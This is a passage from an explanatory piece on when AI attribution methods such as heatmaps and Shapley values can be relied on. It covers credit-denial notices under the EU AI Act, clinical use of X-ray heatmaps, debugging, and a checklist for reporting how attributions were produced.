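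Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring systems. Article 86 doesn't prescribe an attribution method. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing requirements for high-risk systems, so lenders may need to check the current timetable.

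### Relying on a heatmap in the clinic

Suppose a network classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and a heatmap highlights the lower left lung. A radiologist could use the heatmap in two ways.

First, the radiologist can use the map as a pointer, looking at the highlighted area and deciding independently whether anything is there. Even a map that isn't faithful to the network can help if it points to real abnormalities often enough to be worth the time and doesn't draw attention away from others. A hospital can measure both by comparing radiologists' readings with and without the maps.

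A radiologist may also use the attribution map as a reason to trust the diagnosis, on the grounds that the network looked at the lung and so its answer is probably sound. This use depends on the map being faithful to the network. Shanklin and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can lead a clinician to rely on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons. The radiologist can't tell whether the map is faithful by looking at it.

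An axiomatic method doesn't solve this problem. Completeness constrains the sum of the pixel scores, which a radiologist looking at a coloured overlay never uses. The relevant claim is about one network and one scan, such as that nothing outside the highlighted area could have changed the diagnosis. Some of the certificates described in the previous section address such claims for a stated range of changes. Without a certificate, the hospital needs to collect evidence beforehand. It could digitally remove the disease from test scans, confirm that the network's output falls, and record how often the heatmap had highlighted the diseased area. If the maps were right 90% of the time, someone reading 50 scans a day would still see about five misleading maps.

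Even a perfectly faithful heatmap wouldn't show that the diagnosis is correct, since a network can rely on the right part of the lung and still misclassify it. The network's error rate on similar patients is more informative than any heatmap for deciding how far to trust a diagnosis.

### Following a lead when debugging

A developer needs much less assurance to use the same heatmap. Suppose a network keeps misclassifying X-rays from one hospital, and a quick gradient map highlights a tag in the corner. The developer can paste the tag onto other X-rays, remove it from the original ones, and see whether the predictions change. A false lead wastes only a few minutes, and if the tag does matter, the evidence comes from the experiment rather than the heatmap.

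Some known defects are tolerable when a developer can test what a heatmap suggests. Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted a watermark almost regardless of whether it had been informative in training. A developer who tested the watermark would soon learn whether the network relied on it, whereas a clinician might reject a sound network because of the heatmap. If developers skip the test, an unfaithful explanation can mislead them too. Shanklin and colleagues note that it can hide the source of an error and misdirect the attempt to fix it, for example by prompting someone to remove a harmless feature and retrain.

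Disagreement between methods is also less of a problem in debugging, because the developer can test each possible cause the methods suggest. A lender or clinician who tries several methods has no such test, and may keep the explanation that looks best.

However, a heatmap with nothing suspicious in it doesn't rule out a problem with the network. The methods did badly on blurred backgrounds, and they can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Developers therefore also need checks that don't depend on heatmaps, such as comparing error rates across hospitals.

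### Reporting the choices

Whatever the use, readers need to know how someone produced an attribution. Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that determine what an attribution means, and propose a reporting checklist based on them:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input or distribution
- the path from the reference to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods such as LIME
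- the rule for passing scores back through the network, for methods such as LRP

For a credit notice, the first three describe the Shapley calculation and the last two don't apply. The examples above suggest adding the scale, the grouping of predictors and the number of reasons. Shanklin and colleagues would also have the lender explain how it judges whether a notice is faithful and why that standard suits the notice's purpose. Reporting how often the named reasons change under other defensible choices would help, since a list of settings doesn't show which ones affected the reasons. A model's owner can manipulate explanations, so an auditor should be able to recalculate them independently.

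The table summarises what different uses require.

| Use | Claim made | Property needed | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit denial notice | These factors were the main reasons for the denial | No credit for unused factors; a reference tied to the approval standard | Recalculate with other approved references, and fix each factor alone |
| Advice to an applicant | This change would get you approved | A correct prediction of the model's output after the change | Run the model on the changed application |
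| Dividing up a price or premium | This much of the difference comes from this feature | Completeness | Check the sum, and recalculate with other baselines |
| Audit for a forbidden feature | The model doesn't use this feature | No effect anywhere in the feature's range; a zero attribution is not enough | Vary the feature across its range, or verify formally; test for proxies separately |
| Clinician deciding whether to trust a diagnosis | The network based its diagnosis on this area | Faithfulness on this scan | A certificate for the scan, or tests on edited scans before deployment; also the error rate on similar patients |
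| Clinician taking a second look | There may be an abnormality here | A useful rate of correct pointers | Compare readings with and without the map |
| Debugging | This feature may be causing the errors | None, if leads are cheap to test | Add and remove the feature, then retrain without it |
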